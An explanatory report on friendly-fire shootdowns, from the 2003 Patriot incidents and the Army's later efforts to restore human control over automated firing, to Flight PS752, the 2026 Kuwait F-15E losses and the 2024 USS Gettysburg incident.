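Central Command's investigation took more than 20 months to appear. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the investigation's account of what happened next. One battery reported a missile to the battalion's command center, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected it and concluded that it was heading for the battery's own position. People at all three posts became "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, and the command center ordered two missiles launched.

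Hawley describes the last step differently. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command center, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. CNA likewise describes an automatic launch a few seconds after the order. The standby rule was supposed to give a person one more chance to look at the target, but the order to end standby set off the launch.

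CNA adds that the operator had not examined the track before giving the order and had not been following the available information that identified the jets as friendly. In the Tornado shootdown, however, the contrary evidence never reached the battery.

### A missile that was not there

According to Hawley, interference between radars caused the system to report a false track. The interceptor flew toward a ballistic missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and found White's jet.

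Theodore Postol, a physicist and missile-defense critic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a mechanism. In Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the false target arises when two similar radars follow the same aircraft. A radar works out distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If it picks up an echo of the other radar's pulse, it starts the clock at the wrong moment and puts the target at the wrong distance:

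error in distance ≈ speed of light × timing error ÷ 2

A timing error of 100 microseconds shifts the target's apparent position by 15 kilometers. If that error grew by 10 microseconds every second, the false target would appear to move an extra 1,500 meters per second, far faster than any jet. These numbers are illustrative, and Postol called his account a guess, but Hawley's later description of radar interference supports the general idea.

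If interference was the cause, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first, because two radars that interfere with each other can both show a false missile at about the same time. As with the five witnesses on Vincennes, the crews treated several reports as independent when they may have had one origin.

The Army's board wanted a general to reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the missiles after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command announced that it would discipline nobody. The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so the order in effect removed the Patriot from the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at the coalition.

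### Automatic or semi-automatic?

Accounts disagree about the firing mode, and the word "autonomous" has added to the confusion about the Tornado. The British board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its battalion. FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that the system was in "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily mistake for automatic fire.

According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew launched the missile, had a minute to decide whether to engage, and could have delayed. The summary does not name the firing mode, but this account fits semi-automatic mode best, since the system would then have waited for the crew's command. Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic", but the board was describing the war as a whole. The official findings therefore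 support the view that a human decided to fire at the Tornado, but they do not establish which mode the system was in.

In Central Command's public account of the F/A-18 shootdown, a person ordered the launch, while CNA and Hawley describe an automatic launch after an order to make the launchers ready. CNA and Hawley both had good access. CNA's Larry Lewis briefed the Defense Science Board on the Patriot's performance, and Hawley's team read the documents of the boards of inquiry. The accounts are compatible if Central Command's investigators treated the order to make the launchers ready as an order to fire, which Hawley says it effectively was. In that case, the person who gave the order did not realize it would cause the launch.

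### The Defense Science Board's diagnosis

The Defense Science Board's task force reviewed the Patriot's overall record. Its full report is classified, but the public summary lists three shortfalls and cautions that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

The first problem was identification friend or foe (IFF). Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second was poor communication. Patriots, radar planes and Aegis ships lacked the links to share their data and match their tracks, though commanders tended to assume they did both, and a battery could be "very much alone".

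The third shortfall was how the Patriot was set up to operate. Its protocol was largely automatic and its crews were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The task force estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

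A made-up error rate shows why this ratio matters. Suppose the system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile.

| | Iraq, 2003 | A heavy missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| False missile alerts | about 4 | about 4 |
| Real missiles | 9 | 900 |
| Share of alerts that are false | about 31% | about 0.4% |

The software is equally accurate in both cases. A crew that fired at every alert would be right more than 99% of the time in the heavy attack, but nearly a third of its targets in Iraq would be friendly aircraft. The crews' trust in the software might have been reasonable in the heavy attack they had trained for, but it was much too high for Iraq.

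The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and setting up safe return corridors for aircraft. It judged the missile defense a "substantial success", reporting that all nine engagements of Iraqi missiles were successful or probably successful and that none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Any added human control would have to preserve that performance. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say without slowing the process much.

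Ding is more skeptical, arguing that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. This is persuasive for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had almost nothing on the screen that contradicted the label, although they could still have waited. The argument is weaker for the F/A-18, because the E-3 had already reported the jet as friendly. The Army asked its research laboratory to study the deeper causes, and that study led to changes in training.

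### What 2 in 11 can show

Hawley's 2007 report counts 11 engagements by U.S. Patriot units in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18%. Ding gives three out of 12, or 25%, because he includes the F-16 incident. That incident does not belong in a count of Patriot firing decisions because the Patriot did not fire.

Two errors in 11 engagements are enough to show a serious problem. If only one Patriot engagement in 100 were against a friendly aircraft, the chance of two or more in 11 would be about 0.5%. But the sample is too small to give a precise rate. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, and even that assumes every engagement carried the same independent risk, although commanders changed the procedure after the first shootdown and the two errors arose in different ways. Two cases are also too few to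 show whether automatic mode was more dangerous than semi-automatic.

The figure is also an average over all sorties, so it doesn't measure the danger to a particular pilot. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but the risk was higher than that for pilots who flew near Patriots and close to zero for the rest.

The 18% figure also doesn't measure how well the crews reviewed the computer's recommendations, because it counts only the shots they took and leaves out the false alerts they rejected. Some such alerts did occur. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a reporter who traveled with a Patriot unit, described false missile tracks and friendly aircraft that appeared as missiles. He also remembered a technician from the manufacturer running into a command post and shouting, "Don't shoot!" The crews rejected none of the false missiles if they saw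 only two in the whole war, but 96% if they saw 50.

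## The Army's attempt to restore human control over Patriot

In early 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. Vane, who described a crew's day as boredom followed by a minute of panic, complained of a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation". John Hawley led the resulting study, the Patriot Vigilance project, which grew into a five-year effort to change how crews worked.

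The boards of inquiry had already reconstructed the two shootdowns, but Vane wanted to know how such errors had become almost inevitable in the air-defense branch. In the summer and fall of 2004, Hawley's team read the boards' documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train and operate.

### Hawley's chain of causes

Hawley begins the chain with "undisciplined automation". Engineers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew. Nobody worked out exactly what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how they affected the reliability of computer and crew together.

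Testers had found Patriot's misclassification problem before the war, but developers had not fully corrected it and trainers had not taught it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the problem but never tested whether they could, and crews who had never heard of it did not know to watch for it.

The Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 increased the Army's confidence. Hawley writes in his 2017 report that the Army afterward reduced its crews' training and experience. Training relied on what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", and evaluations measured how well crews performed them. A crew could therefore pass every evaluation without ever questioning a track. The Army also tended to place inexperienced soldiers in the battery's control shelter and the battalion's command center, where people made firing decisions.

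The last factor is automation bias. By 2003, crews had little reason to doubt the computer and little practice checking it, and they were too inexperienced to notice when something looked odd.

Hawley built this model after the shootdowns and was not a neutral judge, because he had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992. But the Defense Science Board's task force also criticized the reliance on automation and the training that supported it, and it finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley briefed Vane. The two groups were not fully independent, since both drew on the Army's investigations. The model also explains why crews were vulnerable better than it explains why these two engagements went wrong, because crews with the same background had fired correctly at nine ballistic missiles.

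### Why Hawley does not mainly blame the operators

Hawley traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

The crews' job had also changed, but so gradually that the Army never rethought its training, procedures or staffing to match. The first Patriot was only one step more advanced than the Hawk, an older missile system that relied more on manual control. Later upgrades added automation until the crews' main job was to supervise the computer.

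Supervising a computer takes more expertise than carrying out each step by hand, because a supervisor has to know how the computer reaches its answers, when they are likely to be wrong and what other information could reveal an error. The Patriot's developers, however, had expected automation to reduce the need for training.

Hawley includes his own profession in this criticism. Since the mid-1980s, the Army had run a program called MANPRINT to check whether soldiers could operate new equipment effectively. Hawley's team reviewed about 20 years of its work on the Patriot and found that specialists had kept assessing the system as if it were manually operated, paying much attention to controls, displays and questionnaires. When tests revealed problems with human performance, officials often dismissed them as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

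### Changes to the firing process

Hawley's team recommended redesigning the operators' role so that soldiers make the final firing decisions, and developing much more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also called for a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and for training with "unbriefed surprises".

The Army's clearest change to the equipment was a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It replaced the standby workaround and required an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. With Weapon Safe on, an order to ready the launchers, like the one before the F/A-18 shootdown, should not be enough to fire a missile.

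Weapon Safe guarantees that someone approves the shot, but it gives that person no new evidence about the target. It would not have helped a crew that believed the computer's label and was willing to fire, like the one that shot down the Tornado.

The Army therefore also tried to improve the information behind the decision. It tested a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion command post, similar to the control room of an Aegis cruiser. If the center worked, it would take over firing decisions from the existing battery and battalion posts, because officials had concluded that "two people inside a van" could no longer do the job. It had to give its staff a better picture of the airspace and still let them decide in time. More staff would not guarantee a better decision, since the Vincennes had a full control room and one insistent person there may have misled several others.

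### The first test of the repairs

In late 2006 and early 2007, the Army tested the center together with Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a major software upgrade that was supposed to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq.

Hawley's team followed the test unit's preparation and found that soldiers finished the scheduled training without reaching the required level of performance. During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and conditions that could cause them were "still all-too-frequent". Crews lost tracks, the system matched tracks incorrectly, and network connections failed, much as in 2003.

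In *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) notes that the Army had only one of the simulators it needed and could test only one battery at a time. The test therefore could not fully reproduce a situation like the F/A-18 shootdown, in which two batteries reported the same false missile. DOT&E also found that the upgrade increased some operators' workload and that some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

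Hawley describes "enormous pressure" to support the upgrade's release and fix the problems later. The Army's procedures made this easier. A program manager had to submit a plan for correcting equipment faults, and progress on it was monitored, but the Army's evaluator could not require such a plan from the commands responsible for training.

### What happened to the retraining

Hawley's team and the Air Defense School then demonstrated another way to train crews, using soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. They based it on deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on difficult cases chosen to extend their skills. Expert operators served as instructors. Hawley reports positive results but gives no figures for the size of the improvement.

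Patriot units could afterward acquire separate training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important. Later products were similar. Halldale's *Modernize the System* describes a tabletop trainer with simulated Patriot displays that the Army supplied to deployed units and its air-defense school. The Army Research Institute developed computer lessons that taught new officers and their assistants how experts approach unclear situations. These lessons were closer to what Hawley wanted, though they cannot replace years of practice.

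Personnel rules were another obstacle. Hawley estimates that an operator needs several years of full-time work just to become competent, but the Army regularly moved people to other jobs before then. Before the 2012 test of the PDB-7 upgrade, many of the test unit's experienced operators transferred to units that were about to deploy, according to DOT&E.

In 2010, DOT&E concluded that the Patriot's complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training". When the Army tested the PDB-8 upgrade in 2016 and 2017, the system hit all five targets in its flight tests, but DOT&E judged that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had after the three previous upgrade tests. The following year, DOT&E reported that the training problems continued and that the upgrade had added new problems in how people and equipment worked together. The Pentagon used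 the test data to support its decision to field PDB-8.

Hawley's 2017 assessment is mixed. The Army had come to accept that the computer could be wrong, which he considers perhaps the most important change. It had added oversight to the firing process, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught soldiers how to query the system about its classifications. But it had not substantially lengthened the training or kept crews in their jobs long enough. Errors like those in Iraq still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and the Air Force still controlled permission for Patriot shots.

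### Can a person watch for hours and judge in seconds?

By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic about supervision itself. He argued that people struggle to stay alert through uneventful hours, and that those who rarely intervene lose some of their skill, so they notice problems and act on them more slowly. He concluded that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

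The 2003 shootdowns support only part of this argument. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the alarm, but their main problem was that they lacked evidence against the computer's label. The F/A-18 case fits better because the operator had not followed the available information that identified the jets as friendly. Operators can also make this kind of mistake without being bored, since the Vincennes crew was in the middle of a battle.

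Hawley draws on research into automation and on long experience, but he gives no measurements of how Patriot crews' judgment changes during a shift. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, who studied Patriot crews, note that little is known about how people supervise automation in air defense. A direct test would show the same false missile to some crews soon after they start work and to others after many quiet hours, then compare how often each group refuses to fire. It would also have to include real missiles, so that a crew could not do well by always refusing.

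Flight tests have not been a good substitute. In both 2013 and 2017, DOT&E asked the Army to launch targets without notice and within longer time windows. This suggests crews had known roughly when to expect a target and did not have to stay as alert as they would in a real deployment.

Hawley thinks careful supervision is possible. He cites nuclear submarines, air traffic control and aircraft carrier decks as places where organizations consistently perform well in unpredictable conditions. But controllers and deck crews are often busy, so their success is weak evidence that someone watching a quiet screen can do the same. Hawley also admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work, which weakens his earlier hope that expertise would solve much of the problem.

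Weapon Safe reduces the danger in a different way, by preventing the Patriot from firing if an inattentive crew does nothing. This lowers the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft but raises the risk of letting a real missile through.

### Better software or better crews?

Others could reasonably prioritize improving the software. If the Patriot labels fewer friendly aircraft as missiles, fewer crews will face a decision they cannot make well in a minute. A software fix also reaches every updated battery and remains when experienced soldiers transfer.

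To see the possible advantage, suppose again that coalition aircraft make 41,000 flights and that the software mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile. The table gives the expected number of mistaken shots for two error rates and two crews.

| Software error rate | Crew stops no mistaken shots | Crew stops 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 flights | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 0.41 | 0.16 |

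Software that is ten times as accurate prevents more losses here than the better crew. To match it, a crew with the old software would have to stop 90% of the mistaken shots and still approve nearly all the correct ones. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile might have been enough to save the Tornado.

Such an improvement is hard to achieve without missing real missiles, because criteria narrow enough to exclude a friendly jet can also exclude an unusual missile. Developers also cannot correct a fault they don't know about. Better criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented the false ballistic missile detection that led to the F/A-18 shootdown. And if errors become rarer, crews have fewer chances to learn to recognize them and more reason to trust the next label.

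Army Technology's *US Army and Raytheon conduct first flight test of PDB-8 configured Patriot* described the newer PDB-8 software as able to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. DOT&E later found PDB-8 comparable to or better than the previous version overall, but the details are classified, so outsiders cannot see how often it still mislabels friendly aircraft.

The Army is also replacing the Patriot's command posts with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which combines data from several kinds of radar. This could give an isolated battery the wider view of the airspace it lacked in 2003. An early version failed a test in 2016. According to the DoD Inspector General (2019), it could not correctly identify air and missile threats. DOT&E says immature software and a lack of operator training limited soldiers to basic missions in that test.

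The Army completed a fuller operational test in October 2022, but the evaluation is classified, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. Sherman (2025) reports in *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* that soldiers used IBCS to intercept two maneuvering cruise missiles in October 2025. That result is evidence about the system's ability to stop an attack, but it gives little indication of whether the system would spare a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

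Software and training also affect each other. PDB-6 was meant to make the system safer, but it demanded more of its operators. Hawley warns that poorly trained crews make test results hard to interpret, because a mistaken shot could be due to the software, the crew or both. Separating the two would require testing the old and new software, each with both ordinary and expert crews.

Such a test would need airspace as crowded as Iraq's was in 2003. DOT&E first recommended in 2005 that the Army test its air defenses in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, and was still recommending this in 2017. According to Legis1, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in June 2026 that staff cuts had limited DOT&E's ability to oversee weapons testing.

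## Shootdowns with little automation in the decision: Flight PS752 and Kuwait, 2020 and 2026

Crews in the Patriot shootdowns acted on a computer's wrong label, but there is no public evidence that a computer recommended the shot in two later incidents. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighter-bombers, whose crews survived. Investigators have published far more about Flight PS752 than about the Kuwait incident.

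### Flight PS752

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It was retaliating for a U.S. drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected a counterattack, so the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that protects its political system, stationed missile units around Tehran. One was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range system that carries its radars, missiles and crew of three or four on one vehicle. The international airport stayed open, and nine flights took off that morning before PS752.

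Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021. Three months later, the Government of Canada published *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), in which a forensic team checked the Iranian account against public evidence and classified intelligence. The team had no access to the crash site, the witnesses or the Tor's recordings, and the Canadian government was seeking reparations from Iran. The team still accepted much of the Iranian sequence of events.

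That sequence began when the crew misaligned its Tor by 105 degrees. Crews have to align a Tor with north so that its display shows targets in the right direction. The airliner was climbing away from the airport to the southeast, but on the screen it seemed to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The operator took it for a cruise missile. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, then commander of the IRGC's aerospace force, later said the air-defense network had warned of incoming cruise missiles several times that night.

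The false direction alone should not have made the airliner look like a missile. Experts told the Canadian team that the misalignment would not have affected the readings of the target's speed or climb. But the team could not find out how precisely this Tor showed altitude, and such screens typically mark any unidentified object with a simple icon. An IFF query may have been useless, because Russian military equipment can use a different radio band from civilian transponders. The vehicle's camera might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, if the crew used it. The Canadian report is inconsistent about how much the crew could have known. According to one passage, an operator who uses a Tor properly should be able to tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, but according to another, the system cannot easily do this by itself.

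The Tor's computer automatically marks a radar contact as a target once the contact meets set criteria. But in Iran's account the operator analyzed the information and categorized the target as a threat, and neither report describes the computer labeling the target "hostile" or recommending fire. The operator did trust a false bearing on a screen, but a person had introduced that error.

### How long the operator had

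Hajizadeh told reporters that the operator had "10 seconds" to decide. The times in the Canadian report, most of which come from Iran's own investigators, show a longer interval:

| Tehran time | Event | Seconds since misidentification |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | Operator probably misidentifies the airliner | 0 |
| 06:14:19 | Operator tries to report the target, according to Iran | 23 |
| 06:14:39 | First missile launched | 43 |
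| 06:14:56 | Cockpit recorder picks up a sound like a detonation | 60 |
| 06:15:09 | Second missile launched | 73 |

The operator therefore had about 43 seconds before the first launch, including 20 after the attempted report. Janes (2020), a defense information company, also concluded from Iran's interim report that the crew tried to pass on the warning within 30 seconds of detecting the target. Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of the decision, but no interval in the timeline is as short as ten seconds.

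The decision window probably had not closed at 43 seconds either, because the operator fired again half a minute later, when the target was apparently still within reach. In that half minute, the operator could have made another call, looked through the camera, or watched the target's height for longer. But the operator could not have been sure of having that time. A real cruise missile would have kept coming, and attackers usually try to destroy air-defense units first, so a crew that waits may be risking its life.

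The operator made a separate decision to fire the second missile. According to Iran, the operator saw that the first had not destroyed the target and fired again, a method called shoot-look-shoot. Looking between shots could show whether the target was still flying, but not what it was. Experts told the Canadians that the operator could probably have stopped a missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance. Iran reported that the second missile failed. Video suggests that it exploded, but the Canadians could not determine whether it did any damage.

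### The permission that never came

Iranian procedure required the operator to verify a target with a Coordination Center and wait for its command to fire. Iran's investigators wrote that the operator's message never reached the center and does not appear in its recordings. OPSGROUP, an organization that shares safety information among aircraft operators, reported from the interim findings that firing without a reply broke the approved protocol.

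This was management by consent, with the consent to be given by people somewhere else. But if Iran's account is right, the Tor could launch without any signal from the center, so the safeguard depended entirely on the operator's obedience. The operator fired before anyone at the center could give or refuse approval, so the approval was missing altogether rather than a formality.

The center might have refused permission to fire, because it should have had a good chance of recognizing the error. Iran's military had cleared the airliner to start its engines about 20 minutes earlier and, according to Iran, received civilian radar data on the flight. But the operator would have reported a target in the wrong place. Staff who looked there would have found no airliner, and could have concluded either that the Tor was misaligned or that the target was hostile. The Canadian team expected a competent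 command post to notice the mismatch, but a hurried one might have missed it.

### What the Canadian team disputed

The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without permission. It also found no evidence of a deliberate attack on a civilian aircraft. Its objections were about how the error arose and who else could have prevented it.

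Iran said that the Tor had moved 100 meters at 04:54, lost its alignment, and then stood by until 06:07, five minutes before PS752 took off, which would have given the crew almost no chance to notice the fault. The Canadians doubted that a unit on the highest alert would stay inactive for more than an hour, and noted that such a short move does not normally require a new alignment. They thought the unit had probably been operating for about six hours. If so, several earlier departures would also have appeared to come from Iraq, and the operator's superiors "very likely" missed many opportunities to correct the fault.

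That conclusion rests on how the unit should have worked, because Iran has released no record of earlier exchanges between the operator and the center. The team's experts accepted that a radar on standby would have made the misalignment harder to find. Still, nobody shot at the earlier flights. If the Tor's radar was on and showing them at a false bearing, either the operator recognized them as airliners or someone at the center did, and the check worked until the message about PS752 was lost. If Iran's version is correct, PS752 was the first departing airliner the operator saw after switching the radar on.

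The reported communications failure is also uncertain. The Canadians could not confirm that the operator ever tried to call. They found no evidence of jamming, which Hajizadeh had raised as a possibility, and noted that a network failure should have affected other missile units too. They thought it more likely that the network could not carry all the messages or that the staff had too many to process. In the second case, the volume of messages would have prevented the human check one level above the person who fired.

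The broadest objection was that the operator was not the only one to blame. Iran had rated the risk of misidentifying flights from the airport as "low" and kept the airspace open without warning airlines. Closing the airspace would have protected the airliner even if the operator made the same mistakes. Iran's one precaution for flights like PS752 was the military clearance before departure, and it has not explained whether word of that clearance ever reached the missile unit. Its accident investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their task. In a statement on the Canadian findings, the Prime Minister of Canada and two ministers held Iran's civilian and military authorities fully responsible.

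### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The Kuwaiti shootdown happened on the third day of the U.S.-Israeli war with Iran. According to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down the jets during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. The jets went down at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on 1 March, just after 7 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait. The full statement, in Iran Watch's *U.S. CENTCOM* (2026), adds that all six crew members ejected safely and that the cause was under investigation.

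Within two days, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Its sources were three people familiar with initial reports, who said that Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time (TWZ, 2026). Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cites separate Air & Space Forces Magazine sources who also believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter had fired. Many people had taken "air defenses" to mean a missile battery on the ground, which was reasonable because Kuwait operates Patriots and a Patriot had shot down the British Tornado near there in 2003. Central Command declined to comment, but its original wording would also fit a fighter defending Kuwait's airspace.

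The physical evidence also supports this account. TWZ noted that one F-15E fell with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire, and that all six people survived, which suggests small missiles fired from behind. Heat-seeking missiles can home in without a radar beam, which would also explain why the crews might have had no warning. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes a video that appears to show the engagement at close range in a clear blue sky, although nobody had confirmed that it was genuine.

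Later reports have done little to explain the shootdown. Janes covered an interview aired by Iranian state television on 17 June, in which three Iranian pilots claimed that their low-level raid on an American camp had so confused Kuwait's forces that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s. The pilots had an obvious interest in taking credit. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* that the Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for the U.S. Congress, listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire. The listing confirms friendly fire but does not explain the mistake. Neither government appears to have published a completed investigation.

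If the F/A-18 account is correct, a pilot fired each missile, possibly after seeing the targets. The Patriot crews lacked that kind of independent evidence, so the case would show that it is not always enough. But a pilot can see a jet that is still too far away to recognize, and nobody has said how long the pilot had, whether the F-15Es' IFF worked, or whether a controller on the ground had assigned the targets. A controller could have been relying on a computer's wrong label, so although the public record contains no sign of an automated recommendation, it does not rule one out.

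On 5 March, before that record was available, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) mentioned the reports about the F/A-18 but wrote that the "general consensus" blamed a Patriot. It acknowledged that the cause might be software, human error or both, but still presented the incident as a warning about AI without offering evidence that AI had played any part.

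The United States lost another jet in December 2026. According to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, Central Command preliminarily found that the pilot ejected because another U.S. aircraft had wrongly targeted the jet. The finding does not indicate whether a person or a computer misidentified the jet.

### Automation as one possible cause

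PS752 shows that a human check can fail without an automated recommendation. The operator had less than a minute, a false bearing and no contact with the people who were supposed to decide. The Kuwait shootdown is much weaker evidence, because the public does not know what the person who fired saw or heard. Neither case shows that automation is harmless. To learn how much danger it adds, researchers would have to compare how often crews with and without automated recommendations fire at the wrong aircraft in similar conditions, and no such figures exist for these incidents.

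This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Better classification software might have saved the Tornado in 2003, but it could not have delivered the Tor operator's message. Another kind of automation might have helped, such as a computer that compared the Tor's tracks with the known positions of airliners and raised an alarm when every track was off by the same 105 degrees.

A lock that prevented launch without a code from the center would also have saved the airliner, if the center had withheld the code. But a missile unit with such a lock cannot defend itself once it loses contact, and an enemy could disable every unit by cutting the network. For this reason, armed forces often delegate permission to fire during an alert, which leaves the decision with a crew that may have no way to discover its own mistake.

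## USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the crew of the U.S. Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18F Super Hornets for cruise missiles and fired at them. The jets were about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet seconds after its two-person crew ejected, and the second missed. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. Unlike the operator who shot down Flight PS752, the cruiser's crew was in contact with people who knew what the aircraft were.

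The Navy released its investigation a year later, after blacking out much of the text. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group (the carrier, its escorts and its aircraft), and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means subordinates speak up firmly when something looks wrong.

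Accounts give different dates because the investigators used Zulu time, the military name for Greenwich time. According to Air Force Times, the ship fired at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Zulu on 21 December, about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December in Yemen. Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* uses the earlier date, and most Navy statements use the later one. Air Force Times gives the report's length as 152 pages, while RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain, Failures* (2025) gives 600, which may be the total for this report and the three others the Navy released with it.

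### The attack and the returning jets

The Truman had been in the Red Sea for about a week. The Gettysburg, which directed air defense for the Truman's group, had rejoined it only on 18 December. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

On the evening of 21 December the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets, and the Houthis responded sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The report, as quoted by Fabey in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*, describes several hours of defense against missiles and drones. A U.S. official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said that two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones were shot down and that there were reports of more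 drones in the air. The crew therefore had good reason to expect another missile.

The early response also changed the flight plan, as commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the group. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to object. The jet his ship later destroyed was a tanker that had been refueling the defending jets.

Two accounts by pilots leaked within days, and investigators later verified posts of this kind. The Aviationist's *Let's Examine the Pilots' Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024) describes both. The tanker and two defending jets lined up to land about five miles apart, with the tanker in front. When the Gettysburg fired, they were about 20 miles from the carrier, and the cruiser was ten miles behind the carrier.

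The tanker's crew thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned toward them. WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025) reports 92 seconds between the first shot and the second. The second crew had seen the first jet explode. They dived and accelerated, considered ejecting, and then saw the missile's motor burn out. It passed one or two plane lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet, and exploded in the water. The leaked account puts the distance at 100 feet, which is consistent with that estimate because a Super Hornet is about 60 feet long.

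It is unclear whether anyone on the ship helped prevent the second hit. AP reports that the Gettysburg stopped the missile shortly before impact, and The Washington Times (2025) writes that the missile "deactivated". The aircrew described only a near miss. These accounts could all be true if the ship cut off the missile's guidance late. According to the leaked account, the Truman's captain ordered all ships to abort their missiles after an officer on the carrier told him what was happening, but the account does not give the time of the order.

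### Why the jets appeared as "unknown"

The Gettysburg had several ways to recognize a returning jet, and each had a problem that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Air Force Times, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) together describe these problems:

| Source of information | What it could show | What went wrong |
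|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply from the jet | Recurring faults left replies out of date, missing from the display, or unmatched to other data |
| Link 16, a radio data network | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | Poor performance for weeks, and an outage from about 6 to just after 9 p.m. Zulu |
| The ship's radar | An unbroken track of the jet's flight | The crew reduced coverage while a helicopter landed |
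| E-2D radar plane | A second view from above | Its radar malfunctioned |
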